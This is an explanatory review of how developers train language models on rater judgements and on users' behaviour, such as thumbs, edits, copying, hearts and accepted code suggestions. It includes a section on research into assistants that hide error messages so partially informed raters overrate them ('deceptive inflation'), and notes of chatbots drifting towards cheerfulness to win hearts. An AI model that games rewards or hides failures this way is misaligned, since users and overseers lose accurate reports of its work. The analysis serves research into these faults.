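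One remedy is to tell raters to call a tie unless one response is clearly better. If the well-off students called A and B a tie, and each tie counted as half a win for each side, B would win the grant example by 70 to 30. A more general remedy is to collect some scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that uses scored answers to keep the shortfall below a fixed factor. The number of scored answers it needs grows very slowly, in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the number of options. This guarantee is mathematical, with no measured effect on a language model, and it requires scores that reflect true value. Scores can be inconsistent, as with the person who gave the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100.

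### Raters who see only part of what happened

Every case so far assumes that raters know what they are judging. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands, the rater may see only a final message or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who forms a belief about what happened, estimates how good each behaviour is on average under that belief, and makes Boltzmann choices between behaviours based on those estimates. Ordinary training treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so it learns a reward for how good the behaviour looks.

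In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't know anything is broken. The installation works half the time, so an assistant that shows errors averages 2.5 and one that hides them averages 2. But a rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it, an outcome worth 0. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the empty log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. The assistant that hides errors then appears to average 3.5, so training favours it. Training would favour showing errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant the installation had failed.

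Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy gains reward by making raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, the installation program prints nothing when it succeeds. If the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant earns more reward by printing a long log that the user would prefer not to see. The paper calls this overjustification, where a policy sacrifices real value to correct a rater's low opinion of it. It proves that a trained policy must show at least one of these faults if training on these judgements leads away from the truly best policies and what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The same holds for DPO, since it learns from the same judgements.

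The proposed repair includes the rater's beliefs in the formula that links rewards to choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated installation tasks, giving the program the rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the adjusted version found it in three tasks. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the choices in that task did not fully determine the reward. In the task where the adjusted version failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors, so comparing logs could not show how the rater would value the two cases.

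When the choices do determine the reward, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward, so the developer doesn't need to know those beliefs exactly. But even approximate knowledge is hard to get, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about, such as whether the software works. They also suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones in which the rater sees everything.

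## How are preferences inferred from what users do?

A rater who sees only an assistant's final message may believe that the assistant installed some software correctly, but the user who asked for the software will try to open it. Developers want to train on interaction data, the record of what users did with a deployed model, partly because users find out what happens after a response and raters usually don't.

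### The case for learning from users

Users also know what they are trying to do. A user who wants an email about a broken boiler may know that the landlord has already ignored three friendly messages, while a rater comparing two drafts has to imagine the landlord. Drawing on their work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid experts apply guidelines the researchers wrote, and that ordinary users may have other priorities.

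Users' behavior provides far more data than any developer could buy. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code editor Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day for its completion model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Asking users for their opinions yields much less data. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. They also cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make people less satisfied.

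Developers mostly train coding assistants in simulated environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, on live use provides real tasks without having to simulate the user.

The claim that users know best is weaker when they ask a question because they don't know the answer, as many do. When Han and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions, it seemed to be poor at telling accurate responses from inaccurate ones. The claim is strongest for things a user can check, such as whether code runs or whether an email suits their landlord.

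### What developers read into each signal

The table runs roughly from the most deliberate signals to the least.

| Signal | What the developer records | Label it becomes | What must be true for the label to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The press and the conversation so far | Good or bad | The user was judging this response, and not the whole chat or the news it contained |
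| Choice between two drafts | Both drafts and the pick | The pick beats the other draft | The user read both |
| Edit | The draft and the text the user kept | The edited text beats the draft | The user was fixing a fault, and not adding facts the model lacked |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | A key press, or none within a time limit | Good or bad | The user read it before accepting, and rejected it for being wrong, not for being badly timed |
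| Copying | The copy command | Good | The user copied the response because it was useful |
| Regenerating | The request for another response | Bad, or worse than the next response | The user disliked the first response and wasn't just curious about alternatives |
| Next message | The text of the message | Good if it is praise, bad if it is a complaint | A classifier interpreted the message correctly, and it concerned the last response |
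| Return visit | Whether the user comes back | Good for everything in the earlier visit | The responses were what brought the user back |
| Mouse and eye movement | Positions on the screen, several times a second | A predicted preference | People linger on what they like, not on what they find confusing |

Choices and edits give a preferred response and a rejected one, which DPO needs. Most of the other signals concern a single response, so they suit KTO.

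Labels inferred from edits can easily be wrong. If the model leaves a blank for the landlord's name and the user fills it in, the log contains a draft and a version treated as better, even though the draft had no fault. The rule for recording a signal can also produce wrong labels. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that reports a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion, the tool records a rejection before they have finished.

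Copying a response seems to be a safer sign that the user liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy a response only if they like it and are in a situation where people copy things. Under that assumption, every copy shows that the user liked the response, but the absence of a copy could mean either that they disliked it or that they had no reason to copy it. Someone might copy a stilted email just to show it to a colleague, but such exceptions are presumably rare.

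Return visits are the hardest signal to connect to a particular response. Someone who exchanges thirty messages with a chatbot on Monday and comes back on Tuesday leaves no record of which message, if any, was why they returned. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions.

### One log entry, step by step

Suppose the model answers the request for an email about the boiler with a friendly draft, and the user replies, "Too chummy. He ignored the last three, so make it formal." The log now contains the request, the response and the reply.

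A classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, decides whether the reply is praise, a complaint or just the next request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used this approach in 2024, and Liu, Zhang and Choi adopted their categories in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). One category is for praise, and the other four are for complaints in which the user rephrases the request, says the response was wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something it left out. The reply about the landlord is a complaint with a correction.

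Classifiers make many mistakes at this step. Liu and colleagues labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. The model was right 55% of the time when choosing among praise, complaint and neither, but only 42% of the time when choosing between feedback and no feedback, where random guessing would average 50%. The two scores can't come from the same set of answers, because every correct three-way label implies a correct two-way label. A 2026 model would presumably do better. The human labellers agreed with each other well, so the messages were not too ambiguous to label consistently.

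If the classifier gets this one right, it labels the friendly email "bad", but the label doesn't record the reason for the complaint. The model had no information about the three ignored emails, so a developer who attaches "bad" to the original request trains it to avoid friendly emails for everyone with a broken boiler, including people who would have preferred one. This is another example of the hidden context problem, although here the missing fact was in the log.

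In the training update, KTO would make the friendly email less probable without supplying a better version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), from Meta, uses more of the complaint. A model rewrites the response to address it, and the rewrite and the original become a training pair with the rewrite marked as preferred. In this example, the formal email is preferred to the friendly one.

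Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the classifier and the label. They give the model the original request together with the user's later reply, and measure how the reply changes the probability of each token in the original response:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

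Here $x$ is the conversation up to the request, $o$ is the user's reply, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose the model would open with "Hiya" 20% of the time, but only 5% of the time once it has seen the reply. The advantage of "Hiya" is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, so training makes it less probable. The words "the boiler has broken" are about as likely as before, so training barely changes their probability. Scoring each token is much more precise than marking the whole email as bad, but it depends on the model interpreting the reply correctly. It also still penalises the model for something it couldn't have known.

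The last step is a test on live users, usually an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns people to the old or new version and compares what they do. Cursor completes the whole cycle for its Composer model in about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' behaviour into rewards, updates the model, runs benchmarks to catch any serious decline, and releases the new version.

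In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether the training reward already included these two measures, although they do say that part of it came from the model's edits. This matters because a model trained and tested with the same classifier could learn to avoid whatever the classifier recognises as a complaint, and so score better without satisfying users more. Response times, which can be measured without a classifier, also fell by 10.3%.

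### Does training on follow-up messages help?

A benchmark can provide an independent check because its scoring doesn't use users' messages. Liu and colleagues took conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly comparing chatbots, and WildChat, where people used a free GPT service in return for sharing their logs. The researchers applied KTO to two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, rewarding responses that users had praised and penalising those they had complained about. GPT-4 then graded the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short hand-written tasks, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

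With the WildChat data, Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 5.08 out of 10. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with one collection and to 21.3 with the other. Praise was a doubtful label because some of it, in the LMSYS conversations, came from users who were encouraging a model to break its safety rules.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini use the content of the complaints to rewrite the responses that had drawn them, and trained the two smaller models to imitate the rewrites. For comparison, they also used fresh answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same prompts without seeing the complaints. On MT-Bench, the rewrites gave better results than the fresh answers in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, they gave worse results in all four, in one case scoring 31.8 against 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests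 are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Complaints were also not a good guide to which prompts needed work, since fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts did at least as well on WildBench.

The token-by-token method has done better. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that Shi and colleagues compiled in 2024. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each response with a reference, the win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.9% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. Both gained about one percentage point on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The two Olmo models improved by roughly a point on AlpacaEval and less on IFEval. The one clear loss was on hard maths and coding prompts, where Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0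 to 7.8. Apart from Qwen3-4B's improvement on AlpacaEval, the gains were small, but the benchmarks were independent of the training signal, and the training data came from ordinary conversations that weren't held to teach a model.

### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one response in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues chose this signal because it is clearly positive, plentiful with so many users, and linked to whether people keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearted responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up.

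The researchers collected a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, treating responses without one as negative examples. Hearts were a hundred times more common in this data than in real use, so the predicted chances were far too high, but this doesn't matter if a developer only needs to rank responses. The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

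Han and colleagues then trained Llama 3 70B on three rewards at once. Helpfulness, learned from paid experts' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and safety had a weight of 0.3. The third reward, hearts, had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and was trained on the best one. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28% more.

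Those percentages correspond to about 1,000 hearts per million responses for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate model and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The moderate model's increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The test measured success by hearts, the same signal used in training. It shows that the model learned to earn hearts from real people, which a high score from the reward model alone would not show. But people gave the extra hearts mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the clearest change in the responses was a more cheerful tone. The helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one, even though helpfulness was part of the training reward.

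A rise in the number of people who kept using the chatbot would have been better evidence, but Han and colleagues leave that for future work. The link they found between hearts and continued use offers little reassurance. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the aggressive model increased hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, which would predict a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of staying.

### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

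Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code. In 2022, an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot used an older solution, a separate small model that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor's method instead changes the completion model itself.

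The algorithm needs data from the version it is updating, so Cursor releases new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update take 1.5 to 2 hours in total.

In September 2025 Cursor announced that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Again the measure is close to the training signal. A model can also raise its acceptance rate simply by withholding doubtful suggestions. The published figures fit that explanation, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, which means the total number of accepted suggestions would barely change. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, or 300. The new model would show 790 in the same period, and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487, and fewer interruptions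 are a real benefit to someone who is trying to concentrate.

Acceptance also doesn't establish whether the code was good. GitHub's *The road to better completions* uses a stricter measure for Copilot, the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. This is harder to inflate because code that they accept and soon delete doesn't count. But it is an independent measure only if the model's developer keeps it out of the reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, report a 17% gain in user satisfaction for a film recommendation system. They calculated satisfaction from sentiment and simulated engagement, both of which were in the training reward.

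### Mouse and eye movements

People may not know they are giving the least deliberate signals in the table. Chang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick unfamiliar topics and question chatbots about them. In 695 cases, the worker saw two responses side by side and said which was better. Meanwhile, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where on the screen the worker was looking, about ten times a second.

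The researchers then tried to predict each stated preference. Reward models that used only the text and large language models asked to judge the pairs were both right about 55% of the time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, reached 64% using features such as how long the worker spent on each response and how far down they read. Mouse movements were more useful for prediction than eye movements, especially for long responses, because people have to move the mouse into a response to scroll through it.

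The measure was independent here because the workers stated their preferences separately. But the 64% is probably too high. To choose the 50 most useful features, Chang and colleagues first trained a forest on all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing. With every feature included, the forest was right 61% of the time. Some features also covered the period when workers were entering their verdicts, so mouse movements may have revealed an answer that the worker was already recording.

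Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the responses from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted from text raised the average grade by 0.12. Preferences from the forest that used the mouse without the eyes raised it by 0.35, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that implicit feedback nearly tripled the improvement. The forest with 64% accuracy raised it by 0.19, and the difference between that and 0.12 is within the margin of error. The workers' own stated preferences raised it by only 0.11, even though they are exactly what the forests were meant to predict. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the workers' choices. The tripling needs to be replicated before anyone relies on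 it, because the results vary so much between similar reward models.

The people in this study were raters who had agreed to be recorded, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, and were reading to compare responses. Someone reading a recipe while cooking may leave the mouse still for ten minutes on a response they love. The method also can't score a response that nobody has looked at, because the behaviour is part of the reward model's input. Each new round of training would need people to read the new responses first.

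## What does interaction data leave out or distort?

Interaction data can show that a user copied a response they liked, but a user who likes a response, reads it and closes the window leaves the same record as one who hated it. Most of a developer's data therefore doesn't show whether the user liked the response. Meta's researchers treated every response without a heart as a negative example, which counted the lack of a reaction as disapproval.

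Users who don't react to a response aren't necessarily dissatisfied with it, and some kinds of response draw reactions far more readily than others. When someone asks what to do about a broken boiler, for example, the model sometimes gives a factual list of steps and sometimes a conversational reply that talks the problem through. Users like the conversational reply more often, but few have reason to paste it somewhere.

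| | Factual answer | Conversational reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those users who copy it | 60% | 5% |
| Users who copy it | 42% | 4.5% |
| Users who like it and don't copy it | 28% | 85.5% |
| Users who dislike it | 30% | 10% |

Treating copying as a sign of liking ranks the factual answer above the conversational reply, even though users are more likely to like the conversational reply. If the base policy gives each response half the time and the reward is the predicted chance that a user copies the response, training at λ = 0.1 makes the model give the factual answer 98% of the time. If the reward were the chance that a user likes the response, the same training would make the model give the conversational reply 88% of the time.

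Treating uncopied responses as disliked is a mistake for 48% of the uncopied factual answers and 90% of the uncopied conversational replies. Statisticians call such data positive and unlabelled, because some examples are labelled positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that almost all methods for such data assume every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. Under that assumption, a developer can correct the copy rates by dividing them all by the same number, but here that would leave them in the same wrong order.

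The correct adjustment divides each copy rate by that response's own propensity, the chance that a user who likes it will copy it. Dividing 42% by 0.6 gives 70%, and dividing 4.5% by 0.05 gives 90%. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains how to train an unbiased classifier this way when the propensities are known, but interaction logs don't contain them.

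### Silence is not approval either

A developer who treats the absence of complaints as a sign that all is well may miss many failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

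That figure includes many conversations in which the user had no chance to complain, since nearly two-thirds consisted of one request and one response. For anyone who plans to learn from follow-up messages, the fairer number is the share in longer conversations, where 50% of failures, still a large portion, had no overt sign.

The labels also come from a model. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they worked from a summary of signals in each conversation, and on 86% when they read the conversation itself. Agreement between two models doesn't establish that the users would have called these conversations failures. The most common pattern was users leaving abruptly, which people also do when they have what they came for.

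Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and they report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This last result means little, because the simulated conversations end with the model's answer, so no user could object.

In a comparison of subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often spot a mistake and tend to say so. Training on complaints will therefore correct a model most where users can check its work. It will do least to correct confident wrong answers that users accept and sometimes copy.

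### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, presented a method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that is meant to deal with both gaps. They call it ImplicitRM. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the response, $T$ is 1 if the user is in a situation where they would act on liking it, and $Y$ is 1 if they copy it. Every user who sees a response belongs to one of four groups. The table gives the size of each group in the boiler example.

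| Likes it? | Would act? | Copies it? | Factual answer | Conversational reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 42% | 4.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 18% | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | No | 28% | 85.5% |
| No | No | No | 12% | 9.5% |

These percentages, like ImplicitRM, rely on the assumption that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user would act is independent of whether they like the response. This may not hold for real users, since someone delighted with an answer is presumably more inclined to keep it.

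Two small networks read the same numerical summary of the prompt and response, which comes from a language model whose weights stay fixed during training. One estimates the chance $p$ that a user likes the response, and the other estimates the chance $e$ that a user would act.

Training alternates between two steps. It begins by working out, for each uncopied response, how probable each of the three uncopied groups is under the current estimates. The chance that the user liked the response anyway is

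$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-e)}{1-pe}$$

For the factual answer, with $p$ = 0.7 and $e$ = 0.6, the probability that the user liked it even though they didn't copy it is 0.28/0.58, or 48%. Training moves the network that estimates $p$ towards a label of 100% for a copied answer and 48%, instead of 0%, for an uncopied one. The other network gets its labels for acting from the same calculation with $p$ and $e$ exchanged. Training then repeats with labels calculated from the new estimates.

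Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute from users' true likes and dislikes. In the boiler example, the 42% who copied count as 1 and the other 58% count as 0.48, which averages to 0.70, the true share of users who like the factual answer.

### Can it tell liking from copying?

The theorem applies only when the group probabilities are already correct. Calculating them requires the correct $p$ and $e$, which are what the developer set out to find.

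Suppose the current estimates are swapped, with $p$ = 0.6 and $e$ = 0.7. They also predict that 42% of users copy the answer. Each uncopied answer is now labeled 31% liked (0.18/0.58), so the labels average 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, which matches the current estimate of $p$. The same happens with any pair of estimates whose product is 0.42.

The pair the method reaches then depends on where it starts. In the simplest case, each response has its own $p$ and $e$, and each round adopts the new labels in full. The ratio $(1-p)/(1-e)$ then stays constant across rounds. If the two estimates start equal, they stay equal, and both settle at the square root of the copy rate. That gives 65% for the factual answer and 21% for the conversational reply, so the ranking is still wrong.

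Real networks share their parameters across responses, which could in principle add information. But ImplicitRM's two networks have the same architecture and input, and swapping them doesn't change the predicted copy rates, so the copying data can't determine which one estimates liking. That may depend on their random starting values or on the unchanged language model beneath them. By default, this was an existing reward model, so it probably already separated good responses from bad. Starting from a reward model can't fully explain the published results, because the method also beat the naive approach with Qwen3 and Llama 2 models.

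*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, points out that missing labels can mean either that few examples are positive or that people rarely label the positive ones. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) calls separating these two explanations "clearly impossible in general". Researchers make additional assumptions to tell them apart.

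One such assumption is that both chances follow logistic curves with different parameters. Furmańczyk and colleagues show that the data then determine those parameters. Identifying which curve describes liking still requires further information, because the product of the two curves is the same in either order. The result also doesn't cover ImplicitRM's networks, which are more flexible than logistic curves.

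Another assumption is that a developer can identify some responses that everyone likes. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* calls this local certainty. If every user likes code that passes all their tests, and 60% of them copy it, the propensity for that kind of response is 60%. It is much harder to name a conversational reply that every user is certain to like.

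### What ImplicitRM's experiments test

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of responses already scored for helpfulness, overall quality or harm. They split the scores at the median into liked and disliked, simulated the copying, and measured how much of the variation in true preference each method explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
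|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

ImplicitRM led on this measure in all three, though it had the lowest average error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, the simulation used a single copying rate for all liked responses. Simulated users were set to act on every liked response and half of the disliked ones, and the program then hid copies at random until a chosen share of the liked responses remained copied. The rule for disliked responses had no effect on the data because simulated users never copy what they dislike.

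So the experiments include missing negatives but not the bias in the boiler example. In this simulation, the copy rate ranks responses correctly on average, and the naive method errs mainly by making every estimate too low by the same factor. Consistent with this, the naive method trailed ImplicitRM on UltraFeedback by about 65 percentage points when users copied 10% of what they liked, and by 10 points when they copied 90%.

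An ablation, which disabled one part of the method to test its contribution, has the same problem. Freezing the network that estimates propensity, the probability that a user acts on a response, cut the explained variation on PKU-SafeRLHF from 79% to 65%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that propensities differ between responses. But liked responses all had the same propensity in their simulation, so the drop seems more likely to have come from freezing the network at a wrong value.

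The method does seem to help when the copying rate is uniform. The researchers used each reward model to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and a judge model rated the trained model's answers to a set of harmful prompts. It rated 93% of answers as safe with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competing method and 84% with the naive reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, cancels any uniform error of scale, so ImplicitRM had probably learned a better ordering as well. These experiments can't show whether it would ever put the conversational reply ahead of the factual answer.

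### Who presses the thumbs buttons?

Thumbs buttons let dissatisfied users give the negative feedback that is otherwise missing, but most users press neither button, and those who do are not a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines what a developer can learn from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

Suppose 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users each press a button 5% of the time, 40% of users were satisfied. If the rates are instead 2.5% for satisfied users and 15% for dissatisfied users, 80% were satisfied. The counts fit both cases exactly because there are three unknowns (the share of satisfied users and the two response rates) and only two counts.

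Morandi and Viswanathan simulated user ratings of answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of which counted as good. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Giving each topic its proper weight raised the estimated share of good answers to 36%. Three statistical models that allowed for unequal response rates without being given them produced estimates between 30% and 85%. The researchers then gave a model approximate response rates, about 7% for satisfied users and about two and a half times that for dissatisfied users, and it estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

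The hints were good, since the simulation used an average of 7% and a typical ratio of about three. Morandi and Viswanathan claim that any operator can read such figures off a feedback dashboard. That doesn't seem right, because a dashboard shows the number of thumbs-up per answer, which depends on both how many users were satisfied and how readily they respond. In the example above, it would show 2% in both cases. The hints can also make the estimate worse. When the simulated dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than anyone else, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

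For training, a reluctance to press thumbs-up matters less than these numbers suggest. If $q$ is the share of satisfied users, and $r_{\text{up}}$ and $r_{\text{down}}$ are the two response rates, then

$$\ln \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \ln \frac{q}{1-q} + \ln \frac{r_{\text{up}}}{r_{\text{down}}}$$

When the last term is the same for every response to a prompt, it adds a constant to a reward based on these log odds, which does not change the optimal policy. The developer underestimates overall quality but still ranks the responses correctly.

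The ranking goes wrong when users are more likely to report some faults than others. Suppose a model can write a requested script in two ways. The first version satisfies 80% of users but crashes for the rest, and a fifth of those press thumbs-down. The second satisfies only 60% because it is slow, and 2% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. If 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up in either case, then per 1,000 users the first version gets 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and the second gets 12 and 8. Only 29% of the first version's ratings are positive, compared with 60% of the second's, even though the first satisfies more users.

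### What users praise and complain about

Follow-up messages contain more information than a button press, if a classifier can detect it. In the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, most follow-up messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

The researchers' classifier, GPT-4o-mini, missed much of this feedback. Based on its scores for telling feedback from other messages, it would flag 394 of every 1,000 follow-ups, be right about 241 of them, and miss another 431 that did contain feedback. With the researchers' new instructions, it found 36% of the feedback, up from 27% with the instructions from earlier work. More data would compensate if the errors were random, but a classifier may well find a blunt "that's wrong" more easily than a polite rewording, which would add another selection bias.

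Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues scored thousands of user messages for toxicity with an automatic tool and found that, in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read the messages, they found users praising the model for not refusing requests it should have refused. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, praised requests in LMSYS averaged 0.18 and random ones 0.31. In WildChat, praised requests averaged 0.33, slightly above random ones, so the problem depends on who is using the system and why.

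A training method such as KTO treats each compliment as evidence of a good response and makes that response more probable. This could partly explain why KTO training on LMSYS messages lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench, but the study didn't isolate the cause, and labelling errors could also have lowered the score. Refusals don't explain the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common among responses that drew praise as among those that drew complaints.

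### A failure or a new wish?

When someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model may not have done anything wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* to separate complaints that apply to everyone from those that apply to one person. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether complaints from a collection of public conversations should change the answer for all future users who ask the same question. It classified 47.9% as complaints that should. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86%.

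By that estimate, about half of the complaints don't justify changing the answer for other people. A developer who trains on the rewritten recipe teaches the model to give vegan pasta recipes to people who never asked for them.

New wishes may partly explain why training on rewritten responses helped on MT-Bench but not on WildBench. A rewrite that satisfies a wish missing from the original request looks worse to a judge that sees only that request. Liu and colleagues compared the rewrites directly with fresh answers from the same model. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the rewrite 19% of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint.

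Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error at a time, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. Gemini repaired 86.3% of the errors without a complaint and 95.6% with one that explained the fix. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 42.7% and 77.9%. Even when the simulated user said only that something was wrong, the repair rate rose by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

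Yet when a judge model compared Gemini's two repairs without seeing the complaint, it preferred the unaided one 38% of the time and the aided one 27%, and the rest were ties. When only the aided repair had removed the error, the judge picked it just 55% of the time. It often missed errors that a similar model had failed to find unaided, and it tended to reward changes of style.

This is a serious objection to judging user feedback by automatic grades. It applies to the training results of Liu and colleagues, since GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, but it doesn't overturn them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the complaint while the models revised an answer, and didn't train any model on the results.

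Their evidence from real complaints is also weaker than their evidence from planted errors. After they discarded the personal wishes, Gemini resolved 89% of the remaining complaints when given them and 70% when not. But "resolved" means that the new answer met the request in the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. A person checked some of these automatic verdicts, and agreement was not far above chance, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the planted errors was 0.81.

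### Which response does a complaint concern?

Liu and colleagues assign each complaint to the response just before it. They acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier response, but don't estimate how often.

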